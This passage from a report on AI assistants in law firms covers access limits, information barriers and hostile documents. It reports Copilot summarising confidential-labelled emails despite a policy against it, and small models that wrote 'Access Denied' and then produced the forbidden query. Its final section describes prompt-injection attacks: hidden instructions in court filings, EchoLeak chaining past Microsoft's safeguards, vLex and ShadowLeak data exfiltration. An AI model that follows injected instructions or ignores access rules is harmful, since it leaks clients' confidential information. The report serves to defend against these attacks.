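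Text sent in a message permanently leaves the store's controls, so a lawyer should read and send each message the AI system drafts. This takes perhaps a minute per message and defeats the purpose of an agent meant to handle routine correspondence alone. A firm might make an exception for fixed messages that contain no text from the store, such as a notice that a document is ready.

*Changing permissions* should stay with administrators. An agent that can edit access lists can enlarge *U*, which would undo all the other limits. Staff will still have to make sharing requests by hand.

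### Where to enforce the limit

The limit on what the model can reach has to sit in ordinary software between the model and the documents, because telling the model in the prompt to use only the lease matter doesn't change what its credential can open. The software can apply the limit before the search, after the search or when the store releases the text.

**Filtering before the search** means the search engine searches only documents on a permitted list, such as those with the right matter number. Text from other matters stays out of the results as long as the list and the filing are correct, which makes this the strongest of the three methods for confidentiality. A memo filed under the wrong matter number will appear in searches for that matter and be missing from searches for its own. The list can also be out of date. Microsoft warns that on a site with more than 500,000 items, Restricted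 Content Discovery could take more than a week to take full effect in search and Copilot. An administrator who switched it on in an emergency might wrongly assume it had worked at once.

**Filtering after the search** means that the engine searches the whole store, and software then removes results the user isn't allowed to see. One weakness is that it may leave too few results. Suppose that a question about notice periods brings up the ten most similar passages in the store, and one in ten similar passages belongs to the right matter. There is a 0.9^10, or about 35%, chance that the filter removes all ten and the assistant reports that it found nothing. Fetching 100 passages makes that very unlikely, but about 90 of the passages fetched for each question would then come from other matters, and the AI vendor would receive them if the filter runs on its servers.

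The other weakness is that a removed result can still leave a trace. According to Microsoft, when a policy blocks Copilot from using a labelled file, Copilot doesn't read its content, but the file still appears in the answer's citations. As with folder names, the title alone may reveal confidential information.

With **a final check at the store**, the store confirms the user's rights before it releases each document, so access doesn't depend on an index's out-of-date permissions. However, the check normally tests only *U*. It will release any wrongly shared document, and any document from the lawyer's other matters, because the lawyer may open them. File names and snippets may also reach the model in search results before the check happens. And if the connector signs in to the store with a service account, the store checks that account's rights instead of the user's.

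The best arrangement for a law firm is to filter by matter before the search and have the store check each document before releasing it. The filter limits *M* and *T*, and the check keeps *U* current. Neither helps with a misfiled document that the whole team can open. Filtering after the search is acceptable as a stopgap if it runs inside the firm's own systems and removes titles as well as text.

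### Asking a model to decide who may see what

All three filters compare fixed values, such as a matter number or a name on a list. Keeping those values correct is tedious, so researchers have tried giving a language model a description of each person's role and letting it decide what that person may access. The most serious error here is a wrong permit, where the system releases something it should have withheld, because a lawyer who is wrongly refused loses time but can ask again.

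*ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) uses such a model at two points. The model first judges whether someone in the user's role should be asking the question, and later whether the finished answer suits that role. In between, the system adds the role to the search and checks the answer against the retrieved text. The test used 603 spell descriptions from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, in which each character class may use only certain spells. Of the 389 test questions, the system was supposed to block 261 and allow 128.

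The best of four models correctly decided whether to allow a question 85% of the time, against 91% for a fixed filter that matched the user's role to tags on each document. The model's published scores imply that it wrongly allowed 9% of the questions it should have blocked (about 23 of 261), against 2% for the filter. Across the four models, this error rate ranged from 7% to 12%, against 1% to 7% for the filter. The model with the lowest rate achieved it by refusing often, and its scores imply that it also refused about 63% of the questions it should have allowed.

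The comparison probably favours the model-based system. Some of the fixed filter's errors arose because the answering model had learned the game's rules in training and answered without any document. A model is unlikely to have memorised a client's lease, so the fixed filter should do better on a firm's private files than it did here. Lorenzo and colleagues accept that the gap may be too large for highly regulated settings, and they did not measure how much the extra steps slow the answers.

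Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, tested a harder version in which the model had to apply written access rules to database queries. They compared three designs. In the first, one model reads the rules and either writes the query or refuses. In the second, one model writes the query and another checks it against the rules. In the third, they trained a model on examples of correct decisions. Wrong permits rose steeply as the rules got longer:

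| Design | Short rules (about 2,700 characters) | Medium rules (about 8,000) | Long rules (about 22,700) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model decides and writes | 12.8% | 22.8% | 19.2% |
| A second model checks | 5.5% | 17.3% | 33.0% |
| Model trained on access decisions | 8.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |

The second design did best on short rules but lost that advantage on long ones. The 40% figure needs some caution because the scores in that row are inconsistent. The precision and recall imply an F1 score (an average of the two) of 0.46, but Klisura and colleagues report 0.55. Even so, the trend is a bad sign for law firms, whose rules are much longer. A firm with 2,000 live matters and 15 names on each would need roughly 360,000 characters just to list who may see what.

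Smaller models also sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then produced the forbidden query. The study tested models that were small or are now old, and it used databases rather than documents. Current models may well do better, but a firm would need evidence that they do on rules as long as its own.

*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that restricted text has already reached the model. The researchers found that telling a model about a user's permissions shifts its hidden states (the numbers it computes while processing text) in a few consistent directions. For each permission level, they trained a small adjustment that pushes the hidden states in those directions as the model writes. The offset version shifts and recombines the values, and the gated version selectively scales them down.

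The team tested both versions on about 16,000 medical documents, with four roles and four permission levels for each. With no controls, two small models disclosed restricted information in about 97% of answers. With the rules written in the prompt, the rates were 9.0% and 42.2%. The offset version cut them to 0.0% and 2.5%, and the gated version to 0.1% and 11.0%.

The offset results are the best of the three studies, but the team trained and tested the adjustments on the same roles and levels. A firm with thousands of matters would need far more adjustments, and it could apply them only to a model whose internals it can change, so it could not use an unmodified commercial assistant. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and describe the method as strengthening existing access controls rather than replacing them.

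A model's judgement is a poor substitute for a fixed filter. If a fixed filter releases the wrong memo, an administrator can find the bad entry and correct it. A model has no such entry, and it may decide differently when the same question is reworded. Models are better suited to searching the store for documents that seem misfiled and listing them for a person to check, because a wrong guess then wastes only a few minutes.

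### Sensitivity labels as a second layer

Permissions usually belong to a folder, while a sensitivity label belongs to the document and can stay with it when someone moves it. If a memo labelled "Highly Confidential" is moved to a folder open to the whole firm, it loses the protection of its original folder but still has its label. A policy that bars the AI system from using documents with that label would then keep the memo out of the system's answers.

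How much this helps depends on how many documents carry the right label. If 70% of a firm's 8,000 wrongly shared documents are labelled correctly and the policy works, 2,400 remain exposed. The real number is probably higher, because people who are careless about folders are likely to be careless about labels too.

A label does nothing on its own. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, advises administrators to check what usage rights a label grants and whether any data loss prevention (DLP) rule, which restricts what software may do with marked content, applies to Copilot. They can't tell either of these from the name "Highly Confidential". A rule for Copilot doesn't apply to other vendors' assistants, three of which read a labelled file in Microsoft's tests.

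Microsoft has been closing some of the gaps. In Office applications, label-based blocking used to cover only files stored in SharePoint or OneDrive, but a change described in Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* extends it to all locations, including a laptop's own disk. This matters to firms that store files elsewhere and open them in Word. According to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026), Microsoft also plans a control that would keep unlabelled sensitive files out of answers in Cowork, one of its AI products, with release estimated for January 2027.

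Labels can also carry over to new documents. *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026) explains that since 1 July 2026, a file Copilot generates takes the highest label among its sources. This protects a summary of a confidential memo but doesn't stop Copilot from reading the memo. It may also label too many documents "Highly Confidential", since one figure from a restricted source is enough to raise the label on a whole report.

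The second layer can fail too. On 21 January 2026, customers began reporting that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential, despite a policy against it. Microsoft tracked the fault as CW1226324 and issued an advisory on 3 February. In the advisory, Microsoft attributed the fault to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February.

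Microsoft told ITPro that the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). The emails were the user's own, and access controls had worked. England's National Health Service, where staff saw a notice about the fault, similarly said that no patient information had been exposed, according to TahawulTech.

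That defence covers only who saw the emails. The policy was meant to keep labelled text out of Copilot altogether, and Microsoft accepted in its statement that Copilot should have excluded it. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, calls the incident a failure of policy enforcement. For a law firm, Sent Items is about the worst folder for this to happen in, because it holds the advice that lawyers have emailed to clients. If a client had refused the use of AI on its matter and the firm had relied on a label to honour that, Copilot could have summarised the firm's advice without anyone opening a file they shouldn't. A lawyer might then have pasted the summary into a note for a wider group.

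Even when the policy worked, Copilot could reveal that sensitive material existed. After the fix, Office 365 for IT Pros sent a labelled message about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. Copilot withheld the content but replied that it had found an internal reference marked as sensitive.

In The Stack, Harry Mylonas, a governance architect at Microsoft's competitor AWS, criticises executives who believe that applying a label satisfies their duty of care. According to TechInformed, public copies of Microsoft's incident feed don't show when the fault began, how many organisations it affected or how many emails Copilot processed. A firm that had promised a client to keep AI away from the client's correspondence would therefore have to work out from its own logs whether it had broken that promise.

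## Keeping information barriers intact

Limiting an AI system to one matter at a time keeps most clients' files apart, but this is enough only if the lawyer is allowed to work on that matter. Where clients' interests conflict, a firm must keep particular people away from particular matters, and it may have to prove to a court or a former client that it did. An AI system makes this harder because it can pass text across a barrier without anyone opening a file.

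### Why barriers exist and what the law expects

Under the ABA's *Rule 1.10* (2023), if a conflict with duties to another client stops one lawyer from taking a case, generally nobody else at the firm may take it either. That would make it very hard for lawyers to change jobs, so the rule has an exception. If a newcomer brings the conflict from a previous firm, the new firm may keep the case without the former client's consent, as long as it screens the newcomer from the case.

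Model Rule 1.0(k) defines screening as isolating a lawyer from any participation in a matter, through timely procedures that are reasonably adequate to protect the information. (Kansas Courts' *Rule 1.0* has the same definition under a different letter.) The ABA's comments include denying the lawyer access to the firm's files as a screening measure (Spahn, 2022, *ABA Model Rules Specific Notes*). When the screened lawyer has joined from another firm, that lawyer may not share the fee from the matter, and the new firm must promptly send the former client a written notice describing the screening procedures. If the former client asks, the lawyer and a partner must also certify at reasonable intervals that they have complied. The ABA added the certification requirement in 2009, probably to hold firms to the most rigorous form of screening, according to Downey Law Group (2011).

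A partner who signs such a certificate is also making a statement about the firm's AI systems. If an assistant can show the newcomer a passage from the case file, the statement that she has no access to it is false, even if the document store blocks her from opening it.

Under an Illinois opinion summarised in the Illinois State Bar Association's *Rule 1.10 Imputation of Conflicts of Interest*, a firm can use screening only when a lawyer joins, not to separate existing colleagues from one another's conflicts. For conflicts among existing colleagues, the firm usually needs the clients' consent, which they often give on the condition that it keeps an information barrier in place.

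After a lawyer leaves, Rule 1.10 also lets the firm act against that lawyer's old client, even in the same matter, unless a remaining lawyer has material confidential information about the matter. The old client's documents may still be in the store, unread for years. If an assistant with access to the whole firm's documents quotes one of them to a lawyer on the new case, that lawyer has the information, and the firm may have to withdraw.

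English courts put a heavier burden on the firm. The leading case is the House of Lords' *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v. K.P.M.G (A Firm)* (1998), reported in 1999. KPMG, an accountancy firm, had spent 18 months investigating for the prince in a private lawsuit, using some 168 staff and earning about £4.6 million. In July 1998, soon after that work ended, KPMG agreed to help the Brunei Investment Agency trace large transfers out of its funds, work that was partly against the prince's interests.

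KPMG's precautions look thorough even now. It chose staff who confirmed they had none of the prince's confidential information. It put the London work in a locked project room in a different building, used separate file servers and deleted the electronic records of the earlier project. Its solicitors, who held the paper records, interviewed everyone on the new team. They also contacted 146 people who had worked for the prince, but couldn't trace another 23.

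The House of Lords stopped the work anyway. According to *Conflicts of Duty with former Client*, a case digest, Lord Millett held that the risk of disclosure must be real and not fanciful, but "need not be substantial". Judges assume that information moves around inside a firm unless the firm shows otherwise, as Mondaq's *The Great Wall of China or the Walls of Jericho?* (1999) explains. The Independent's *Tuesday Law Report* (1999) adds that a barrier can be enough in law if it is an established part of the firm's organisation, but KPMG had set this one up for the job, inside a department whose staff were used to working together. KPMG lost despite its general experience with barriers; CMS Law-Now's *House of Lords rule on the inadequacy of Chinese Walls* (1999) quotes a description of the firm as "very experienced in the erection and operation of information barriers".

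Lord Hope explained that courts decide such cases before a leak because it may be very difficult afterwards to prove how the information got out, who passed it on and what harm followed. Nearly everything therefore depends on the measures already in place. A firm whose assistant searches one store for both teams has less separation than KPMG had in 1998, and would have to persuade a court that its access lists compensate for this.

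A barrier around a few people is easier to describe and defend. The England and Wales High Court decided *Young and Irby v. Rhodes and Attwood* (1999) three months after *Bolkiah*. In that case, 659 members of a Lloyd's insurance syndicate were suing an accounting firm when their own expert accountants announced a merger with it. Only four people at the expert accountants' firm had worked on the claim. The court's order included a schedule setting out an information barrier, so barriers could still be used after *Bolkiah*.

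Banks also have a statutory duty. Section 15(g) of the US Securities Exchange Act requires registered broker-dealers to establish, maintain and enforce written policies reasonably designed to prevent misuse of material nonpublic information, such as news of an unannounced takeover. A bank can breach this duty through weak policies even if nobody trades on the information. If its advisers and traders share an assistant that searches both groups' files, the bank would have trouble showing that it enforces its policy.

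### The Brewer and Nash model

Computer scientists worked out a precise version of these barriers long before AI assistants existed. In *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), Brewer and Nash sort clients into classes whose members compete with each other. Two retail chains might form one class and two banks another. People may begin with any client they like, and after that two rules apply:

1. *Reading.* A person may open a client's file only if they have already read that client's files, or have read nothing from any of its competitors.
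2. *Writing.* A person may add to a client's files only if the reading rule lets them open those files and they have not read confidential material from any other client.

The second rule, which prevents indirect leaks, is less obvious. Suppose Ann advises retail chain A and a bank, while Ben advises the same bank and A's competitor, chain B. If Ann puts chain A's expansion plans into the bank's folder, Ben can read them there, even though neither of them has broken the reading rule.

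Under the writing rule, someone who has read two clients' files can't write to either client's folder, unless the material has been disguised so that nobody can identify the client. Few professionals could work that way, because they can't forget what they have read. An AI system can work that way because one session can read a client's files, write to that client's folder and end, and the next session starts with no history.

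This only works if each session is separate. Suppose one service account does all the reading for a firm of 900 lawyers, each asking ten questions a day. If those 9,000 questions are spread evenly over 1,500 clients, each client accounts for about six. The chance that at least one question concerns a given client is 1 − e^−6, and the chance that questions concern both sides of a given conflict on the first day is (1 − e^−6)², or about 99.5%.

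If the firm applied the reading rule to that account, the first question about chain A would close chain B's files to everyone. If it didn't, the account would have read both sides by the evening. The firm therefore has to apply the rule to each combination of user, matter and session:

- Before the AI system reads a document, software checks that the firm hasn't barred the user from the matter, and that the session hasn't already read a conflicting client's files.
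- Before it saves or sends anything, software checks that everyone who can open the destination may also read every source the session used.

The second check is looser than Brewer and Nash's writing rule because it lets a session combine two clients' files if all the readers are entitled to both. It is more practical, and it still stops Ann's note from reaching Ben.

The store's logs don't contain a user's full history, however. A new hire's conflict usually comes from files she read at another firm, and only the people who checked her conflicts know about it. The firm has to enter that history by hand and pass it to every AI tool she uses.

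### A new hire barred at 10:00

An associate joins a firm's property team on a Monday. At her old firm she acted for a landlord in a dispute with a retail chain, and her new firm acts for the chain in the same dispute. Her account goes live at 9:00 with the property team's access rights. At 9:30 she asks the firm's assistant what the team is working on, and its summary includes the dispute. At 10:00 the conflicts department bars her from the matter, and the document store immediately removes her access to its files.

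The firm should have entered the barrier before it created the account. Under a comment in the State Bar of California's *New Rule of Professional Conduct 1.0.1*, a firm must put screening measures in place as soon as practical after it knows, or reasonably should know, that it needs them. This firm could have known when it recruited her.

Information can now leak in two directions. She must not take part in the matter, so its documents shouldn't reach her. But the screen is mainly there to protect the landlord, so what she knows mustn't reach the chain's lawyers either. Permissions on the firm's files address only the leak to her.

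If a user loses access to a matter at 10:00 a.m. and asks an AI tool about it a minute later, a live connector that uses her own rights will return nothing from the store. But if the tool searches an index that updates its permissions at 2:00 each morning, she can still search the matter for another 16 hours, unless the tool first checks with the store that she can open each document.

A title such as "Landlord dispute – lowest acceptable settlement" reveals confidential information to a screened lawyer even if the store withholds the document's text, so the firm should filter out the matter before the search. The assistant should also refuse without indicating whether restricted documents exist, because a reply such as "I found three documents that I can't show you" confirms that something is there.

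**Shared workspaces.** Suppose a colleague copies 40 documents from the matter into a workspace inside the AI tool and invites the whole property team. The document store's access lists don't cover the copies. Intapp (2026) describes much the same failure in a post promoting its barrier software: the screen still works in the document system, but information gets past it through a workspace. Intapp's example is hypothetical and the company sells the remedy, but the cause is real. A tool that lets people share documents needs its own check on who receives them.

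**Saved memory.** Monday's 9:30 summary is still in her conversation history. If the assistant keeps notes between conversations, it may use the summary again next month. *Agents and Ethical Walls* (Pereyra, 2026), a post for Harvey, raises a similar worry about agents that work on one matter and later on another on the other side of a barrier. Pereyra says the earlier context would unambiguously contaminate the new work under current ethics rules, but he cites no authority.

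Memory can also pass on what she knows. If she tells the assistant that the landlord always settles before trial, and the assistant saves that to a memory shared by the property team, it may pass the remark to the chain's lawyers. Access lists don't prevent this, because nobody has opened a file. The firm should keep separate memory for each matter and switch off shared memory for teams with a screened member. When a barrier goes up, the firm should lock the screened person's earlier conversations about the matter instead of deleting them, because it may later have to show what she saw.

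A partner on the case asks the assistant for a note on recent rent disputes and saves it in the property team's know-how folder. The note includes the chain's best argument, and the new hire has permission to open it. Brewer and Nash's writing rule prevents this kind of leak. A firm can enforce the rule by giving each AI-generated document every information barrier that applies to its sources.

Some products move new documents between systems automatically. On 18 August, DeepJudge (2026), which sells search software to law firms, announced that work created in Legora would be carried back into its own system. Before switching on such a link, a firm should find out whether the information barriers still apply after a document is moved.

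### Group chats and tuned models

The last two routes are harder because several people receive the same output. On Thursday someone adds the new hire to a group chat where an assistant answers the property team's questions. The firm has also tuned a model on its own documents, meaning it trained the model further on them so that it would draft the way the firm does. The firm cannot remove one client's documents from such a model by changing a permission.

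*Position: Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) proposes that software should put a document into training or into the model's input only if everyone involved in the interaction may read it. Bhatt, Rajore and their colleagues work for Microsoft, which uses a version of the method in its Copilot Tuning product.

They argue from the example of an email assistant that searches Alice's mailbox to draft her reply to Bob. The assistant can't distinguish a proper request for a revenue figure in an incoming email from an improper one, because the words may be identical. The difference is who will receive the answer, so the software must check Bob's rights as well as Alice's.

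Human review doesn't reliably stop an AI assistant from leaking confidential information. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, an assistant drafts a reply to Bob that disguises a confidential revenue figure as an ordinary meeting date, and Alice approves the draft because it looks harmless. Filters that look for sensitive patterns would miss the leak for the same reason. Bhatt and colleagues call such filters probabilistic because they catch some leaks and miss others, and argue that only a fixed check on access rights gives a guarantee.

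In a group chat, the assistant may use only the documents that every member can open. If a partner can open 400,000 documents, an associate 150,000 and a secondee from a client 2,000, the assistant can use at most 2,000. One outsider can make it nearly useless, and if an opposing lawyer is copied in, it may have no documents to use. A firm will feel pressure to relax the rule, even though most of the excluded documents are ones that somebody in the chat has no right to see.

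As an exception, Bhatt and colleagues let Alice explicitly consent to releasing a document that Bob can't open. A law firm should switch this off for any matter behind a barrier, because the protection belongs to the client and no lawyer in the chat can waive it. For other matters, the lawyer should approve each document by name. Approving the draft isn't enough, as the meeting date showed. Anyone who joins the chat later should start with an empty history, because the check covered only those present when the assistant answered.

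Applied to tuned models, the principle means that a person may use a model only if they may read every document in its tuning set. The firm then has to choose which documents to tune a model on and which people may use it. Bhatt and colleagues treat this as a graph problem. They link each document to each person or group on its access list, then look for a set of documents and a set of people in which every document is linked to every person.

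Finding the largest such set is computationally very hard, so they use a shortcut:

1. Take each distinct access list in the store as a possible audience.
2. Collect every document that the whole audience may open.
3. Add anyone else who may open all of those documents.
4. Count the links, and choose the combination with the most.

Suppose that the firm has 5,000 precedents open to all 900 lawyers, 3,000 know-how notes open to the 40 lawyers in the property team, and 900 documents on the landlord dispute open to six of those 40. The choices are:

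| Audience | Documents all of them may open | Links |
|---|---|---|
| All 900 lawyers | 5,000 | 4,500,000 |
| Property team (40) | 8,000 | 320,000 |
| Dispute team (6) | 8,900 | 53,400 |

The shortcut uses the first option, but an administrator can choose the audience instead. The property team might find the second option more useful because it includes their own notes. Either way, the dispute documents stay out of any model that people outside the dispute team can use.

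Bhatt and colleagues explain why weaker methods don't suffice. Data loss prevention software can't tell whether an answer came from training documents that the reader may not open. Differential privacy, a mathematical technique that limits how much any one record can affect a model, normally protects single records, but a barrier covers hundreds of related documents. Extending the protection to all of them makes the model perform too poorly to use.

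But the guarantee depends on accurate access lists, and those lists change. Suppose the firm tuned a model for the property team, and three of the 3,000 notes came from the dispute. At 10:00 on Monday the new hire loses the right to read those notes, so under the rule she loses the whole model. If the firm bars one more member of the 40-person team from something in the tuning set each month, 12 will have lost the model after a year unless the firm tunes it again. Bhatt and colleagues leave changing and incorrect access lists to future work. Until someone solves those problems, a law firm should tune models only on precedents it has cleared for everyone, and should treat that clearance as permanent.

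### Barriers in the document store or in a central register

All these checks need an accurate list of who may not see what. A firm can keep that list in its document store, or in a central register that feeds the store, the email system and each AI tool.

The argument for enforcing barriers in the document store is simplicity. iManage and NetDocuments already have barrier controls, and the store checks them whenever someone requests a document. An AI tool that reads through a live connector with the lawyer's own rights is refused the same documents as the lawyer. The firm doesn't have to maintain a second list, keep it synchronised or buy another licence. LexisNexis' *DMS Integration*, a page promoting its Protégé assistant, relies on this approach when it claims that the product respects existing permissions and ethical walls. The page doesn't explain how, and its claim gives a buyer little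 information about text that has already left the store.

A central register covers more places than a document system's own controls. An article in the National Law Review argues that those controls are adequate for AI tools connected only to that system, but don't cover network drives, SharePoint, Teams and other places firms keep sensitive files. The article recommends moving to Intapp's cloud product with an adviser's help, so it isn't a neutral comparison, but its account of the gap is accurate. Intapp's *The three hidden gaps in your ethical walls* adds that an agent may query the matter database, the document store and email at once, and will use whatever it finds in the one system that lacks the barrier. Intapp calls this the most common failure but gives no data.

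A mistake in a register also affects every connected tool at once, such as when someone forgets to enter the new hire's barrier or types the wrong matter number. A register only supplies the rules, so whether a barrier holds depends on how each tool applies them.

Harvey and Intapp announced plans for their connector in February (Intapp, 2026). Intapp says that more than 70 of the 100 largest US law firms by revenue use its Walls product, so many firms already have a register to connect. In March, Pereyra wrote that an AI platform should enforce barriers when it retrieves documents, keeps context and produces output, and should skip any document whose status it can't confirm. He wanted the client matter to be "a hard security boundary" in the product.

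The connector became generally available on 23 July 2026. According to Harvey's release note, *Ethical Walls* (2026), the barriers govern only sharing inside Harvey, so they have no effect unless someone shares something there. They don't cover email or chat outside the product. Changes usually arrive from Intapp within minutes, much faster than a nightly sync. If our new hire's barrier went in at 10:00, she would probably lose access to the matter's content in Harvey shortly afterwards, as long as that content carried a matter number.

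Much of the content in Harvey may have no matter attached. According to Harvey's *Setting Up Intapp Walls for AI (For Admins)* (2026), attaching a matter is optional under the basic setting. A second setting makes people attach one before they share a conversation, a document collection or a review table, but they can still share workspaces, workflow agents and playbooks without one. Both settings are off until an administrator turns them on. Folders synced from iManage inherit their matter numbers automatically, which is the best protection here because it doesn't depend on anyone remembering to attach a matter.

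In its launch post, Harvey (2026) claims that it blocks access whenever it can't confirm that a person is entitled to a resource, and that shared workspaces and playbooks follow the same policies as everything else. This seems to conflict with the guide. If a colleague shares a workspace that has no matter number, the software has no barrier to check, so the new hire can probably open it. A firm that buys the connector should turn on both settings and forbid sharing unnumbered workspaces. It should also budget for Intapp's cloud version and a separate connector licence, both of which it needs.

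The two approaches are starting to merge. Harvey's *Ethical Walls* roadmap page, which describes a different feature, lists early access planned for July to a feed from iManage's Security Policy Manager. A firm could then keep its list in iManage and have Harvey check it when people share. The roadmap describes the same check, so the same gaps would remain.

Legora's integration with Intapp is further behind than Harvey's but promises to cover more. Legora announced the partnership on 25 August 2026, and the Global Legal Post's *Legora and US legaltech firm Intapp agree strategic partnership* compares the deal to Harvey's. Intapp's page on the partnership, *Supercharged AI for the practice of law*, claims in the present tense that Intapp Walls screens every document retrieval and agent action in Legora before it happens. That would cover the moment when text reaches the model, which Harvey's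 sharing check doesn't. But in the press release, Intapp (2026) says only that Legora "will integrate" with the product in phases, with details to follow.

A firm can rely on its document store's barriers if its AI tool reads nothing else, uses each lawyer's own access rights, and has sharing and shared memory switched off. Once lawyers use the tool to work together, the store's barriers no longer cover everything the tool holds, and the firm needs a register that feeds the tool directly. It should keep the store's barriers too, because only they restrict text before it leaves the store.

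## Limiting the harm from hostile documents

Matter limits and information barriers control who may read a document, regardless of who wrote it. A confidential document store holds a great deal of text by outsiders, including documents an opponent hands over in a lawsuit, drafts from the other side of a deal, and every incoming email that a lawyer files. Some of these outsiders are working against the firm's clients. Their documents sit in the right workspace with the right permissions, so an AI system confined to a single matter can still read them.

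The danger is prompt injection, in which an AI system treats text in a document as an instruction. This can happen because a language model receives the lawyer's question and the retrieved passages together and can't reliably tell which parts come from the lawyer.

People have already hidden instructions to AI models in court filings. *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One* (Lee and Wood, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a man representing himself in Connecticut filed a motion with hidden text telling any AI model to agree with it. The court didn't use AI on filings, but the judge sanctioned him and warned lawyers that "any incoming document becomes a potential vector to corrupt output". Two months earlier, a Brazilian labour court had fined two lawyers about US$16,000 for a similar hidden instruction, which the court's AI system had flagged before the model read it.

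Both attempts were meant to slant a court's reading of one filing. A hostile document can do far more damage inside a law firm, where the AI system that reads it can also open the client's other files.

### Three conditions for a leak

In June 2025 the programmer Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an AI system:

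- the system can read private data;
- it reads text that an attacker controls; and
- it can communicate with the outside world in a way that could carry the data out.

Standing access to a document store exposes the model to hostile documents and gives it more confidential material to reveal. When a lawyer pastes text by hand, a hostile document reaches the model only if the lawyer picks it, and the model can reveal only what the lawyer pasted alongside it. With standing access, an outsider only needs to get a document filed for the model to be able to retrieve it. Suppose a matter holds 900 documents, one of them hostile, and each answer draws on ten passages from documents chosen at random. The chance that a given answer draws on the hostile document is about 1%, and the chance that at least one of 200 answers does is about 89%. Real searches favour documents that resemble the question,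 so a hostile document about the main point in dispute would turn up sooner.

The third condition is harder to spot. An agent that can send email can obviously pass information outside the firm, but an assistant with a read-only connector may be able to as well. If it can search the web, its search terms leave the firm. If its answers can contain links or images, the lawyer's browser may contact an outside server when displaying them. Saving a draft to a folder that the other side can open also exposes information.

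### EchoLeak and Vincent

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that met all three conditions. Copilot could place an outsider's email in the same input as the user's internal files, and it could be led to follow instructions in the email. Displaying Copilot's answer could then send internal data to an attacker's server, even if the user had only asked an ordinary question.

Microsoft had several safeguards, including a detector for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links, and a list of approved web addresses. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that each had a gap and the attack combined them. Aim Security, the company that found the flaw, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public announcement on 11 June. Customers didn't have to do anything and couldn't have fixed it themselves. Microsoft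 rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers.

The second flaw was in Vincent, a legal research assistant from vLex. When Vincent repeated text from an uploaded document in its answer, the lawyer's browser could run that text as code. PromptArmor's *Screen takeover attack in vLex (legal AI acquired for $1B)* reports that a false vLex login page could appear over the chat and send whatever the lawyer typed to an attacker. Other code could run too, and it would run again whenever somebody reopened the chat. PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI vendors, thinks attackers could have used the flaw to take over a lawyer's session and reach client data. It didn't find a way into other customers' accounts.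 vLex made repairs before PromptArmor published its findings, in December 2025 according to Lee and Wood.

In PromptArmor's test, the user uploaded the document, so the flaw didn't depend on standing access, but a connector would remove the need for an upload. As with Filevine's leaked token, the damage from a stolen login depends on how much access it gives.

### Separating incoming material

The most direct defence is to keep outsiders' text away from the firm's own confidential documents. Reddy and Gujral argue that Copilot should never have combined outside emails with a user's internal files and question. They suggest wrapping outside text in markers and telling the model not to follow instructions inside them. This is easy to do, but it works only if the model complies. It is safer to file incoming material in a separate collection and let the AI system read it only in a session that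 can't open anything else.

A firm can do much of this filing automatically, since its email system records which messages came from outside and litigation teams already keep opponents' documents together. Drafts are harder to sort because, after three rounds of negotiation, a lease in the firm's own folder contains paragraphs by the landlord's lawyers, with comments in the margin. Any document that has been outside the firm should count as incoming, even if one of the firm's lawyers saved it last.

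Lawyers often need to use untrusted and confidential documents together. A litigator may want to know whether an opponent's emails contradict the client's witness statement, and an assistant that can't open both together can't answer. PromptArmor advises vLex customers to mark collections that may contain untrusted documents and restrict who can see them, which a firm can easily do. It also advises banning uploads from unverified internet sources. A firm can follow that advice for case studies found online, but not for an opponent's evidence.

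Firms can also screen documents as they arrive. Lee and Wood recommend this because a reviewer can't tell from an answer whose instructions the model followed. They suggest asking vendors what their software strips from a file, what it flags, and whether it logs those flags. Removing invisible text is worthwhile, but it won't catch instructions in plain view. The software should strip only the copy that goes to the model, because the original may be evidence.

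### Closing the ways out

When a task needs both confidential and incoming documents, the firm should close the routes by which information could leave during that session. Keeping permission to send separate from permission to read closes the most obvious one. The AI application should also block outside images, remove outside links from answers, and switch off web search.

Lawyers will have to open a separate session, without client files, to check a public company register or look up a recent judgment. Links back to the source documents help lawyers check answers, so the filter should allow links only to the firm's own document store. The list of exceptions has to be short. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's list of approved addresses because a Microsoft service on the list could pass requests on to an outside server.

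A firm can't block every request an AI agent makes to outside servers from its own network. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a flaw that leaked data from ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it was connected to Gmail. The agent ran on the vendor's servers, so the request that carried the data out might never have appeared in the user's browser or the company's monitoring. The firm therefore needs the vendor to block such requests, and should test that it does.

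### Asking a person to approve

Having a lawyer approve each outgoing message works best when messages are few and the approval screen shows the recipient, the full text and any attachments. Approval would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the data left when the answer appeared on screen, so there was no separate step to approve.

Approving messages also wears people down. Suppose that each of 900 lawyers approves ten messages a day and that one message in 10,000 is hostile. The firm would receive about one hostile message a day, but each lawyer would see one only about every 1,000 working days, or four years. Few people would still be reading carefully by then. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives this fatigue as a reason to want fixed rules, and adds that attackers can also trick the approver. A firm should save approvals for unusual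 cases, such as a new recipient or an attachment from a restricted matter, and block the rest outright.

### Detectors and model training

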